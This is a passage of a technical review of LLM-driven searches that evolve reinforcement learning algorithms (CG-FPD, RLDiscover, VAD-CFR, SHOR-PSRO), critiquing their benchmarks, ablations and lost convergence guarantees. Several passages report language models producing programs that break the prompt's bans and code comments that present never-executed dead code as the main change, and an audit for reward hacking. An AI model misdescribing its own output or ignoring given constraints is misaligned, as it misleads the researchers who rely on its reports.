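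At the usual discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the last reward in an episode counts about 0.00004 times as much as the first. The simulator measures speed at the robot's neck, so the robot can get a burst of speed by throwing its tail forward. It then gets stuck, but by then the discounted rewards are too small to matter. With γ at 0.9999, SAC and three other standard algorithms learned to swim like a snake and scored above 300, compared with 247.5 for CG-FPD. Franceschetti and colleagues conclude that comparisons on Swimmer without this fix should be reconsidered.

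There is less evidence on PPO, which they did not plot. Stable Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing Swimmer-v3* lists a discount of 0.9999 but shows no score. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), which used a version of Swimmer without episodes, raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 improved SAC by 685% but PPO by only 68%. SAC with the right discount would therefore probably beat CG-FPD, but PPO might not.

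The evolved rules would be useful if they removed the need to choose a discount factor for each task. *RVI-SAC* (2024) found that 0.99 was SAC's best discount factor on five of six robot tasks but not on Swimmer, so someone who had to use one setting everywhere would get poor results on Swimmer. To show that CG-FPD avoids this problem, the researchers would have to run it with the same settings on all ten tasks.

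It is also unclear how CG-FPD avoids the trap. It plans only a short way ahead, so it probably doesn't succeed by giving more weight to later rewards than SAC does.

### Known parts in a new combination

Sygkounas and colleagues describe the algorithms as new combinations of existing mechanisms and do not claim to have found a new principle of learning. They attribute this to how the search is set up and to the limits of the language model. CG-FPD combines a learned environment model, planning by sampling, and training a policy to copy a planner, all of which existed before. They consider this combination uncommon, mainly because the planner serves only as a teacher and there is no value function.

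CG-FPD violates the opening prompt, which forbids cross-entropy methods and imitation learning. It refines its plans with the cross-entropy method and trains its policy to imitate them. The prompts for mutation and crossover repeat the ban on policy gradients and temporal-difference learning but omit the ban on cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, so these could reappear in later generations.

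DF-CWP-CP is a borderline case. Its planning objective is a discounted sum of predicted rewards, squashed and weighted by confidence, though the researchers say it is not a return. Training follows the objective's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. This is close to a policy gradient computed through a model, although it avoids the specific formulas named in the prompts.

The opening prompt also told the model to avoid the names and terminology of existing algorithms. This may have been meant to encourage originality, but it makes the results harder to read. For example, "latent flow regularization" is a new-sounding name for comparing the policy with running averages of itself. Researchers who know the field have to translate such terms before they can recognize a familiar part and its known weaknesses.

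To test whether CG-FPD performs worse without a value estimate, the researchers trained a network to estimate values with temporal-difference learning. They added its estimate for the last predicted state to each plan's score, as a bonus of limited size. The bonus was off for the first 50,000 steps and whenever the estimates were too inaccurate.

| Task | CG-FPD | With value estimate |
|---|---|---|
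| MountainCar | −105.8 ± 10.5 | −122.1 ± 7.3 |
| LunarLander | 241.2 ± 11.0 | 194.7 ± 7.0 |
| Reacher | −2.67 ± 0.15 | −3.27 ± 0.11 |

Peak performance dropped on all three tasks, but results varied less between seeds. The researchers conclude that a learned value biases CG-FPD's planning and that the lack of long-term estimates does not limit its performance.

That conclusion goes too far. The table leaves out Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Acrobot, where CG-FPD is weakest and a value estimate might help most. The researchers tried three bonus sizes but kept the other settings, which they had chosen for the version without the bonus.

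Another problem with the MountainCar result is that the value network has almost nothing to estimate, because it learns from the normalized reward, which is 0 on ordinary steps. The formula then divides the network's output by the spread of that output, which can turn small random differences into a sizeable bonus. The drop on this task may come from adding noise to the planner.

A better test of the ban on standard parts would be to run the same search without it, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Sygkounas and colleagues leave combinations of standard and new mechanisms to future work. RLDiscover starts from standard algorithms, but its search differs in too many other ways to be used for this comparison.

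## RLDiscover: rewriting the components of SAC, PPO and DQN

RLDiscover, a system by Li and colleagues, starts from the standard parts of reinforcement learning algorithms, which Sygkounas and colleagues forbade. It has an unnamed language model rewrite working SAC, PPO and DQN programs piece by piece. The evolved programs scored higher on average than the originals in all 26 task-algorithm pairs. For SAC, most of the gain disappears when the search starts from good public code.

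### Five functions in a fixed training loop

Each program consists of five Python functions. A fixed training loop calls them and passes in the current step t and the total number of steps T, so a function can behave differently early and late in training. The functions also share a memory for values such as running averages. The table shows what each function does in SAC and in the champion (the program that a search returns) for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot.

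| Component | Starting SAC program | HalfCheetah champion |
|---|---|---|
| State encoding | Limits each observed number to between −20 and 20 | Unchanged |
| Value target | Uses the lower of two value estimates | Raises the weight on the lower estimate from 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Critic loss | Squared error | Huber loss, which limits the effect of large errors |
| Policy loss | Standard SAC | Adds a tiny penalty on large actions |
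| Exploration bonus | Leaves the reward as it is | Adds a bonus for unusual observations during the first 60% of training |

The exploration bonus lets the search change the reward as well as the learning rule. All five champions for Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, use it to add shaping rewards, such as one for moving the hand towards an object, much as Eureka's reward functions do. They also turn the raw observations into geometric features of the task, as LIMEN's programs do. When an evolved program succeeds on an arm task that was failing, the cause may therefore be a better reward or better observations, and the new learning rule may contribute little.

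### Single components first, then whole programs

A run proposes 240 candidates in batches of 10. In the first phase, each batch rewrites only one component, and a bandit algorithm chooses which one. The name comes from a gambler who must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best and machines that are almost untried. Here the machines are the components, and the payoff is a batch's relative improvement in score. RLDiscover picks the component with the highest upper confidence bound, which in its standard form is

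r̄ + c · √(ln N / n)

where r̄ is the component's average payoff, n is the number of batches spent on it, N is the number of batches so far, and c is a constant. A component with one batch behind it gets twice the bonus of a component with four. If several batches in a row improve a component by less than 2%, the bandit stops choosing it. Each score comes from one short training run, in which a difference of 2% could easily be luck.

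RLDiscover then merges the best version of each component into one program. It keeps a change only if the score does not fall, because components that work well separately can work badly together. In the second phase, the language model rewrites the whole program, starting from the best one so far and using notes on the mechanisms that made programs in earlier rounds differ from one another.

### Three stages of evaluation

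Training 240 candidates in full would be very expensive, so most of them get only a short trial.

| Stage | Training steps | Seeds | Test episodes | Typical time | Programs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50,000 | 1 | 5 | 9 minutes | 230 |
| Validation | 200,000 | 2 | 10 | 78 minutes | 18 |
| Confirmation | 1 million | 3 | 20 | 5 hours | 5 |

The times are for SAC. DQN's final stage has 500,000 steps and 30 test episodes. In the second phase, the best program of each batch advances to validation, along with any others that clear a threshold. The top five at validation advance to confirmation.

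On six locomotion tasks, a run used about 87 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues estimate that training all 230 screened programs in full would take about 1,330, roughly 15 times as much.

The saving is only useful if short runs identify the right programs. Validation scores agreed well with final scores (rank correlation 0.80). Screening scores had a correlation of 0.73, but much of that comes from pooling tasks on which all programs score high or all score low. The evidence is therefore weakest for screening, the stage that removes 92% of the candidates. Screening also favours programs that learn quickly early on, and it can't show the effect of any change that a program makes after step 50,000. For PPO, a time limit cut short 40–65% of the screening runs.

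### Gains from weak and strong starting code

The 26 pairings consist of 17 tasks for SAC, five for PPO and four for DQN. The last row of the table shows a separate experiment, in which the search started from two respected public versions of SAC, pytorch_sac and CleanRL.

| Starting program | Tasks | Median gain in return | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' SAC | 17 | 39.8% | 0.9% and 363-fold |
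| The researchers' PPO | 5 | 83.6% | 10% and 259% |
| The researchers' DQN | 4 | 32.1% | 4.7% and 161% |
| Public SAC code | 9 | 2.6% | 0.4% and 27.3% |

Li and colleagues retrained the PPO and DQN variants that scored best in the search and reported the new results, so selection inflates these gains less than it might have. The new results were lower than the search scores on seven of nine tasks.

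The SAC median of 39.8%, however, depends heavily on one task. That figure is the gain on Walker2d, the two-legged walking robot, and the next lower gain is 20.1%. The first search on Walker2d reached a gain of about 17%, and the researchers later resumed it. With the program from that first search, the SAC median would have been 20.1%.

The experiment with public code covered only the nine locomotion tasks. On those tasks, the median gain over the researchers' own SAC was also 20.1%, so the better comparison is between 20.1% and the 2.6% median gain over public code. Six of the nine gains over public code were smaller than the combined spread between seeds, including gains of 20% on Hopper and cheetah-run. The only large gain to exceed the spread was 27.3% on Ant, a four-legged robot.

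Evolving a weak implementation often leaves it worse than a strong one. On HalfCheetah, evolution raised the researchers' SAC from 5,094 to 9,054, while CleanRL's version scored 11,002 without evolution. On four of the nine tasks, the evolved program scored lower than unmodified public code. On such tasks, much of what the search found may therefore compensate for a weak starting program.

Li and colleagues did not repeat this check for PPO or DQN, where it is needed more. They reused SAC's training budgets and settings unchanged for both algorithms, and acknowledge that tuning would have given better results. Their evolved PPO scored 4,234 on HalfCheetah, well below Tianshou's ordinary PPO. On CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, RLDiscover's evolved DQN scored lower than the plain DQN that Sygkounas and colleagues used as a baseline. These comparisons are rough because the Tianshou and Sygkounas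 scores come from the best point in training.

### The 363-fold gain on pushing

The largest gain is on mw-push, a Meta-World task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target. The starting program averaged a return of 5.0, and the evolved one averaged 1,825. The standard deviation across seeds was 1,875, larger than the average.

The evolved program's three returns were 240, 4,459 and 776. The best was close to 4,500, which the researchers use as the top of the scale, and the other two were far below it. Without the best run, the average would be 508 and the gain about 100-fold. The ratio is also sensitive to the baseline return, which is close to zero. A baseline of 10 would have halved the ratio without making any practical difference. The improvement is real, since even the worst evolved run beat every baseline run by a wide margin, but someone who trained with this program once could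 easily get a robot that pushes badly.

Other averages on the arm tasks hide similar variation between seeds. The program for inserting a peg succeeded with two seeds and scored 2.7 with the third. For that task and for picking up and placing an object, Li and colleagues suggest reading the result as "evolution finds a solution that sometimes trains". That description also fits pushing. On opening a door, the evolved program's average return was 6.7% higher than the baseline's, but one of its three runs scored 381, while the worst baseline run scored 1,652.

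### Robust critic losses

SAC's starting program trains its critics on squared error. In 16 of 17 SAC champions, the language model had replaced this with a robust loss, which gives less weight to large errors. The best-known robust loss is the Huber loss. For an error e and a threshold d, it is

½e² if |e| ≤ d, and d · (|e| − ½d) otherwise

With d = 1, an error of 10 gives a loss of 9.5 and a slope of 1, whereas half the squared error gives a loss of 50 and a slope of 10. One badly wrong target therefore disturbs the critic much less, which can help early in training, when the bootstrapped targets are often wrong.

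In nine champions, the threshold adapts to the errors seen so far. The program for walker-walk, a simpler walking task, sets it from a running average of the 90th percentile of recent errors. It also penalises overestimates more than underestimates, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 when the two critics disagree by their usual amount.

The Huber loss was already standard for DQN, but it is less clear whether it is better than squared error. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) reports that squared error gave DQN much better results in every environment tested when used with Adam, a newer optimiser than the original DQN's. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) did not reproduce that advantage on Atari games. How an algorithm uses a robust loss also matters. In *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022), an algorithm built around a Huber version of the underlying objective did far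 better on four of five small tasks than DQN, which only clips its errors.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the count of 16 that squared error is suboptimal for training critics. A change can be part of a winning program without having helped it win. Putting squared error back into each champion and retraining would test whether the change helped. The searches also shared a language model, which may propose the Huber loss whenever it is given squared error. Counting how often rejected candidates used the Huber loss would show how much of the pattern comes from selection.

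### Blending two value estimates

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, in its value target. The policy learns to choose actions that the critics rate highly, including those they overrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the minimum as deliberately pessimistic, because underestimates mostly slow learning, while overestimates can lead the policy towards actions that only look good.

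In *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, He and Hou (2020) calculated that if two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the minimum of their estimates is too low by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ.

In 12 of the 17 SAC champions, the target is a blend that can change during training. The basic form gives a weight w to the minimum and 1 − w to the mean. Since the minimum equals the mean minus half the distance between the estimates, the blend is

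(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − (w/2) · |Q₁ − Q₂|

If the estimates are 10 and 14, their mean is 12 and their minimum is 10, so the blend with w at 0.5 is 11. A schedule that raises w over time starts with somewhat optimistic estimates, which encourage the agent to explore, and ends with more conservative ones.

Li and colleagues describe this schedule as "never previously proposed for SAC", which is true at most of the exact formula. He and Hou had already used a fixed weight to blend the minimum and the mean of the two critics' estimates in TD3, a close relative of SAC. In *AWD3*, Cicek, Duran and colleagues (2021) adjusted that weight during training. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did something similar, but used each critic's own estimate instead of the mean.

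Two earlier papers applied similar ideas to SAC. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted a multiple of the critics' disagreement from the value estimate. They noted that a multiple of 0.5 gives the usual minimum, as the formula above does at w = 1. Their "pessimism annealing" makes the agent optimistic early in training to encourage exploration. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, used an asymmetric loss to move from optimistic to less biased targets in proportion to t/T. This raised SAC's average score on ten locomotion tasks from 658 to 746.

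According to Li and colleagues, the schedules of locomotion champions become more pessimistic, while those for arms and driving typically become less so. Their own component tables fit this poorly. The door-opening program has an optimistic term that fades, and one of the three driving programs moves from half pessimism to full pessimism, so both follow the pattern claimed for locomotion. Another driving program uses a fixed blend.

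In three locomotion champions, the new target reverts to the ordinary minimum by the end of training, so any benefit must come from what the agent did earlier.

### Compressed observations

Eleven SAC champions compress large observations, usually with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + |x|)

This keeps the sign and turns 1 into 0.69 and 100 into 4.6, so very large readings, such as those from a fast-moving robot, don't dominate the network's input.

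A similar transform appeared in DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2023. Li and colleagues describe the two as independent proposals, but a language model in 2026 could easily have learned the transform from DreamerV3's paper or code. They acknowledge that neither symlog nor the Huber loss is new, but claim novelty for the combinations and some of the schedules.

Robust losses also appeared in all five PPO champions and three of the four DQN champions. The other changes mostly depended on the algorithm. PPO champions changed how PPO averages rewards over time and limits policy updates. DQN has only one critic, so it had no estimates to blend. The search couldn't change DQN's rate of random exploration, one of the obvious things to improve, because that rate lay outside the five functions.

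### Programs moved to other tasks

To test whether the programs were useful beyond their own tasks, the researchers used four SAC champions to train new agents on nine locomotion tasks. The table leaves out each program's own task. Fitness is the return divided by a fixed upper value for the task.

| Task used in the search | Other tasks improved | Mean change in fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 |
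| Walker-walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 |
| Quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 |

The baseline was again the researchers' own SAC implementation, so some of the gains on this new task may also come from fixing weak code. But three of the four programs clearly contain something that isn't specific to one robot.

The Walker2d program scored 0.669 below the baseline on quadruped-walk, a loss of almost three-quarters of the baseline's fitness. Li and colleagues attribute this to hard-coded step counts, which switch the program's behaviour at fixed points in training, and recommend schedules based on the fraction t/T. That makes sense when training runs differ in length, but every run in this test lasted a million steps, so a switch at step 300,000 was the same as a switch at 30% of training. The step counts may have suited only Walker2d's pace of learning, but a fixed fraction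 would have had the same problem.

The failed program was the earlier Walker2d version with the gain of about 17%, not the final champion. Nobody has tested whether the champion transfers better.

### What reading the Ant program showed

On Ant, evolution from the researchers' own SAC raised the average return by only 1.4%, from 3,733 to 3,786. The small gain could mean that SAC was already near its limit on this task or that the search failed to find improvements. The code suggests the second explanation. Three of the champion's five components (the encoding, the value target and the squared-error loss) were unchanged, and it was the only SAC champion without a robust loss.

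Li and colleagues therefore treat the search on Ant as a failure. They make good use of readable code here, because a neural update rule with the same score would have contained no such clue. The 27.3% gain from public code supports their view that Ant had room for improvement.

It is slightly unclear, however, which Ant program the discussion describes. The paper says it counted recurring changes in each task's best champion from either starting point. For Ant, that would be the program evolved from public code, but the discussion attributes the unchanged components to the failed search. If they belong to the program evolved from public code, they are evidence that large gains are possible with squared error.

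The transfer test gives separate evidence that the search missed better programs. The program evolved on walker-walk improved Ant's fitness by 0.239, which corresponds to a return of about 5,650. This beats both programs evolved for Ant, including the one that started from public code, which reached about 5,190. The same walker-walk program scored about 6,950 on Humanoid, where the two programs evolved for that task scored about 5,280 and 5,640. These are averages over three seeds, and the comparison uses the best of several transferred programs. Even so, testing the best programs from other tasks would have added little computation to the search.

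### The audit of champion programs

Before reporting a champion, the researchers reloaded its code, checked that all five functions were present, compared its structure with the starting program, and confirmed that its score could be reproduced in the final evaluation. These checks guard against mistakes such as a faulty file causing the system to run the original program instead.

The researchers also read every champion for degenerate behaviour, by which they mean reward hacking, breaking the evaluation rules, or changing settings outside the five functions. They report that all 26 improvements passed. The appendix that should give the criteria and outcomes instead describes the recurring changes, so readers can't tell how strict the check was.

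Programs were allowed to change settings through the five functions. One champion multiplies the reward by 5, another by 10, and the walker-walk program changes how fast SAC adjusts its bonus for varied actions. The baselines had fixed settings, so some of the gains may come from tuning that a person could have done without a new algorithm.

Reading the programs showed that several are misleading. All four DQN champions contain code for combining two critics, which never runs because DQN has only one. In three of them, the language model's comments describe this dead code as the main change. The LunarLander program also appears to adapt its discount factor during training, but that code never runs either.

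PPO normally gives a small bonus for keeping actions varied, but the PPO champion for Hopper has the sign reversed and penalises variety. It still scored 3,526, compared with 1,920 for the baseline, and its scores were similar across three seeds. The mistake may be harmless, or less variety may help on this task. Retraining with the sign corrected would show which explanation is right.

### Which parts of the search matter

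Li and colleagues tested what each part of RLDiscover contributes by comparing the full method with five reduced versions on eight pairs of task and algorithm. They ran each version three times on each pair, for a total of 144 searches.

| Version | Mean fitness |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.731 |
| No bandit phase | 0.704 |
| Full training of every candidate | 0.700 |
| Medium training of every candidate | 0.694 |
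| No division into components | 0.687 |
| Short training of every candidate | 0.687 |

The full method comes first on average, but the researchers call these pooled results directional. The differences vary between pairings by 1.3 to 4 times their average size, and none of the five comparisons is statistically significant (p-values from 0.195 to 0.383). The last three versions give every candidate the same amount of training, but they also lack the bandit phase and the division into components, so they don't isolate the effect of staged evaluation.

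One task accounts for most of the apparent benefit of dividing programs into components. On LunarLander with DQN, the full method scored 0.752 and the undivided version 0.465. This difference makes up more than four-fifths of the full method's advantage across all eight pairings.

Staged evaluation looks most useful for SAC, where the full method's mean fitness was 0.784, compared with 0.728 for short training and 0.700 for full training. For PPO, full training of every candidate did better than staged evaluation on both tasks. The researchers had set the promotion thresholds using SAC, and they claim an advantage for staged evaluation only for SAC.

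With the same computing budget as the full method, the version with full training could train only 13 SAC candidates, but it still scored highest on four of the eight pairings. The 15-fold saving is relative to training all 230 candidates in full, and a much smaller search with careful evaluation is a serious alternative.

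## AlphaEvolve on learning algorithms for multi-agent games

RLDiscover's programs were hard to judge because their returns were noisy and had no known maximum. Small card games allow a cleaner test because a computer can calculate exactly how far a strategy is from perfect play. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used this distance as the outer score for evolving two families of game-playing algorithms. The evolved algorithms match or beat the best hand-designed ones on most of the games tested. But the edits break the mathematical guarantees of the original algorithms, and some of the new constants are suited to the length of the test runs.

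### Regret and exploitability in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and get one card. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then call or fold. If neither folds, the higher card wins. This is an imperfect-information game because neither player sees the other's card. Situations that a player can't tell apart form an information set, and a strategy gives the probability of each action in each information set.

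Suppose a player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If the opponent would bet with either card, calling averages 0 and folding averages −1, so a player who calls half the time averages −0.5. The regret of an action is how much better it would have done than the player's strategy, here +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding.

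Regret matching adds up these regrets over time and plays each action in proportion to its positive total. The player therefore always calls in the next round. If the opponent now bets only with the king, calling loses 2 and folding loses 1, so the regrets are 0 for calling and +1 for folding. Both totals are then 0.5, so the player goes back to calling half the time.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy alone. Exploitability measures the distance from this point. For N players with strategies σ, it is

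(1/N) · Σ [value of player i's best response − value of player i's current strategy]

If one player could gain 0.2 chips per hand by switching and the other 0.1, exploitability is 0.15. It is zero only in equilibrium.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs regret matching at every information set in a game. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the other players' actions lead there. If r_t(a) is the weighted regret of action a in iteration t, the total after T iterations and the next strategy are

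R(a) = r_1(a) + … + r_T(a)

σ(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0), summed over all actions b

The strategy can keep swinging from one iteration to the next, as the queen's did, so CFR returns an average of the strategies. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of this average falls towards zero at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant factor, where T is the number of iterations.

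Researchers have designed faster versions of CFR by hand. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero, so the player can quickly return to an action that did badly earlier, and it gives later strategies more weight in the average. With CFR+, the player holding the queen would have ended up folding two-thirds of the time. Discounted CFR (DCFR) shrinks old totals at every iteration. Predictive CFR+ (PCFR+) guesses the next regret and adjusts the strategy before observing it.

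### Policy-space response oracles

CFR visits the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead build up a population of complete strategies. Each round has three steps:

1. A meta-solver assigns probabilities to the strategies found so far, using a table of how they score against each other.
2. An oracle finds the best response to that mixture.
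3. The new strategy joins the population, and the table grows.

The meta-solver determines which strategies PSRO finds. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock first adds paper. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play only paper, so a Nash solver would add scissors next and complete the set. A uniform solver would mix rock and paper equally, and the best response to that mix is paper, which is already in the population.

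PSRO also needs a solver to turn the final population into one strategy for evaluation. The training solver should help find useful new strategies, while the evaluation solver should make the best use of those already found.

### How AlphaEvolve writes and scores the code

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a general system for evolving programs. Users mark the blocks of code that may change and supply a function that scores the whole program. The system then runs the usual search loop, drawing earlier programs from a database. The language model normally returns edits, each giving the exact text to find and its replacement, rather than rewriting the whole program. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code with thousands of model outputs, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, evolved one short function and needed millions.

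Li, Schultz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In CFR, the model started from CFR+ and could change how the program adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages strategies. In PSRO, it could change the training and evaluation solvers, which both started as uniform.

The search used three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker (a slightly larger poker game), Goofspiel with four cards and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The outer score was exploitability after 1,000 iterations of CFR or 100 rounds of PSRO. Each candidate got a score for each of the four games and an average. AlphaEvolve chose each parent by picking one of these five scores at random and favouring programs that did well on it. The researchers chose the published programs by their average scores.

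One in five prompts included a request for simpler code, but none of the scores rewarded simplicity. Novikov and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade simplicity. The winning CFR program has 16 numerical settings.

### VAD-CFR

The winner is called Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR, or VAD-CFR.

| Step | CFR+ | VAD-CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Add up regrets | Adds the new regret and resets negative totals to 0 | Shrinks the old total, multiplies positive new regrets by 1.1 and keeps negative totals |
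| Choose the next strategy | In proportion to the totals | Adds a guess at the next regret and raises positive results to the power 1.5 |
| Average the strategies | From the start, with weight t | From iteration 500, with weights that depend on t and the size of the regrets |

Before adding a new regret, VAD-CFR multiplies a positive old total by t^α/(t^α + 1), where

α = 1.5 − 0.5v

Here v is the "volatility", a running average of the largest recent regret, divided by 2 and capped at 1. At t = 10, the program keeps 97% of a positive total when v is 0 and 91% when v is 1. For negative totals, the exponent is −0.1 − 0.5v, so the program keeps at most half of each.

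DCFR uses the same formula, usually with a fixed α of 1.5 and an exponent of 0 for negative totals. When regrets are small compared with 2, VAD-CFR's discounting is therefore close to that of ordinary DCFR. The code stores a single volatility value rather than one for each information set, so that value seems to mix regrets from whichever parts of the game the program visited last.

VAD-CFR chooses a strategy by shrinking the total again and adding the latest regret multiplied by an optimism factor, which starts near 1 and falls to about 0.1 by iteration 900. A code comment describes the result as the regret after the current update, but according to the interface, the total already includes the current regret, so the code counts it twice. This amounts to predicting that the next regret will resemble the current one, which is the idea behind PCFR+. The shortened listing in the paper instead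 adds the same bonus to every action, which would make the strategy more random.

The averaging rule is harder to read. Li, Schultz and colleagues say that it gives more weight to iterations with large regrets, and the code has a factor for this. Another factor reduces the weight of such iterations and more than cancels the first unless the regrets are tiny. What favours large regrets is the exponent on t, which rises from 2 to 3.5 as the largest regret m goes from 0 to 2:

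weight = t^(2 + 0.75m) · √(1 + m/2) / (1 + m^1.5)

At t = 1,000, a strategy with m = 1 gets about 109 times the weight of one with m = 0. Without the change in the exponent, it would get 0.61 times the weight.

Several limits in the code never take effect. The code keeps α above 0.1, although α cannot fall below 1, and caps the exponent on t at 4, although its maximum is 3.5. It also sets a floor of −20 on negative totals to stop the program from ruling out an action for too long. Because the program keeps at most half of a negative total, this floor matters only if a single regret exceeds 10 in size, and the code's estimate of the largest regret is 2.

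Because of that estimate, VAD-CFR's behavior depends on the size of the payoffs. If a game's payoffs are measured in cents instead of dollars, every regret becomes 100 times larger. Ordinary CFR would play as before, because regret matching depends only on the proportions between regrets, but VAD-CFR's volatility would quickly reach its limit, and the floor of −20 could start to affect play.

### Constants that fit the length of the run

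VAD-CFR starts averaging at iteration 500, halfway through the 1,000-iteration evaluation. Li, Schultz and colleagues note that the prompt did not mention the length of the run, so the language model probably did not choose the midpoint deliberately. The search could still have favoured 500, because it scored every candidate at iteration 1,000.

A run that stopped at iteration 400 would have no average strategy, and the outer score does not penalize this. In a much longer run, the delay would hardly matter. With weights of t², the first 500 iterations would make up about 12.5% of the total weight after 1,000 iterations, but only 0.0125% after 10,000. The delay is therefore useful mainly for runs of roughly the length used in the search.

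An earlier search, on slightly different games, produced AOD-CFR (Asymmetric Optimistic Discounted CFR), which changes its exponents gradually over 500 iterations. The number 500 may appear in both searches because they selected for the same run length, or because the model tends to produce round numbers. Unlike the hard-coded steps in RLDiscover's Walker2d program, these constants have not yet caused a visible failure, because the comparisons with other CFR algorithms also used 1,000 iterations.

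AOD-CFR uses more familiar mechanisms. It increases a positive new regret by 10% if the action's total is already positive and reduces a negative one by 10%. It also adds half the difference between the current total and its running average, which favours actions whose totals are rising. Raising α from 1 to 2.5 brings the discount factor t^α/(t^α + 1) closer to 1, so the program keeps more of the old total. The researchers wrongly say that this puts more emphasis on recent information.

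### SHOR-PSRO

The evolved PSRO solver, Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret PSRO (SHOR-PSRO), mixes two ways of choosing probabilities:

σ = (1 − λ) · σ_ORM + λ · σ_softmax

The ORM part is a version of regret matching that extrapolates from the latest change in payoffs. The softmax part favours the strategies with the highest payoffs, using the same exponential weighting that CG-FPD applies to its plans. A lower temperature makes it favour them more strongly.

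During training, λ falls from 0.3 to 0.05 over 75 rounds. The temperature and a bonus for strategies the mixture rarely uses also fall. The training solver returns the average of its internal steps. For evaluation, λ stays at 0.01 and the solver returns its last step.

The ORM part of SHOR-PSRO compares each strategy's payoff with the unweighted average across the population, whereas regret in CFR compares an action's payoff with that of the current mixture. Suppose the equilibrium plays A two-thirds of the time, B one-third and C never. A and B then earn the same payoff, and C earns less. Under CFR's definition, the regrets for A and B would be zero. In SHOR-PSRO, both payoffs are above the average, so both regret totals rise by the same amount and the mixture moves towards equal shares of A and B. The solver can therefore move away from an equilibrium it has already found.

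Even so, the solver works well in the experiments. Its success must come from something other than the properties of regret matching, which its name and comments would lead a reader to expect.

### Results against hand-designed algorithms

The main test games were larger versions of the games used in the search: four-player Kuhn, three-player Leduc, five-card Goofspiel and six-sided Liar's Dice. The baselines included two recent refinements of PCFR+, one with discounting and one with scheduled settings. Across 11 games, VAD-CFR matched or beat the best earlier results on all but four-player Kuhn. On three-player Leduc, its exploitability fell below 0.001 while most baselines levelled off at higher values, but on six-sided Liar's Dice it only matched established methods such as DCFR.

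SHOR-PSRO matched or beat the best earlier solvers on eight of the 11 games. Like Eureka's 83%, both counts include ties.

A later version of the paper tested SHOR-PSRO on games very different from poker, with randomly generated payoffs and three to five players. Each setting had 1,000 games. SHOR-PSRO and a related solver, PM-PSRO, reached lower exploitability than every established solver in the comparison. The comparison didn't include an exact Nash solver because the researchers' version works only for two players. Some runs had only 20 rounds, so λ fell only from 0.30 to about 0.23. SHOR-PSRO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on completing its 75-round schedule.

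### The lost guarantees

CFR's guarantee rests on a simple cancellation. At any information set, the regrets weighted by the strategy's probabilities add up to zero. Under regret matching, those probabilities are proportional to the positive totals P(a), so

Σ P(a) · r(a) = 0

This keeps the totals from growing faster than √T, and the average regret therefore shrinks towards zero. VAD-CFR multiplies positive regrets by 1.1, which leaves

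0.1 · Σ P(a) · max(r(a), 0)

This is never negative and can make the totals grow in proportion to T, in which case the standard proof no longer shows that the average regret shrinks. The averaging rule causes a separate problem, because the proof requires each iteration to have the same weight throughout the game, but VAD-CFR calculates a different weight at every information set.

PSRO with a Nash solver and exact best responses also guarantees that when no best response improves on the current mixture, that mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. SHOR-PSRO's solver can drift away from equilibrium, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

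The evolved algorithms may still converge, but Li, Schultz and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. CFR's own convergence guarantee doesn't cover games with three or more players, and some of the games used for search and testing have that many.

### Exploitability as an outer score

The average return in a game depends on the opponent. A poker program can win a lot against an opponent who always calls and still lose badly to one who adapts. Exploitability measures how much players could gain by switching to their best responses, so a candidate can't score well just by beating one weak opponent. A score of zero means that no player can gain by switching, whereas nobody knows the highest possible return on HalfCheetah or what a perfect MT-Bench score would mean.

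The researchers computed exploitability by going through the whole game, and PSRO used exact best responses and payoffs. The scores therefore contain no noise from random seeds and don't depend on a grading model. Selection can still favour programs that happen to suit the four search games.

Exact scores also make the missing proofs less important in small games. A final strategy with an exploitability of 0.001 is that close to equilibrium regardless of how the algorithm found it. In games too large for this check, users would have to rely on a proof or on experience from smaller games.

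Exploitability doesn't measure computing time. SHOR-PSRO's evaluation solver runs at least 8,000 internal steps each time, but the outer score counts only rounds of PSRO. Averaging across games also gives more weight to games where exploitability is still high. If two games have exploitabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001, a 1% improvement on the first raises the score twice as much as solving the second. With more than two players, even zero exploitability doesn't protect a player against two opponents who change their strategies together.

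## Can a discovered objective be read? Code compared with neural networks

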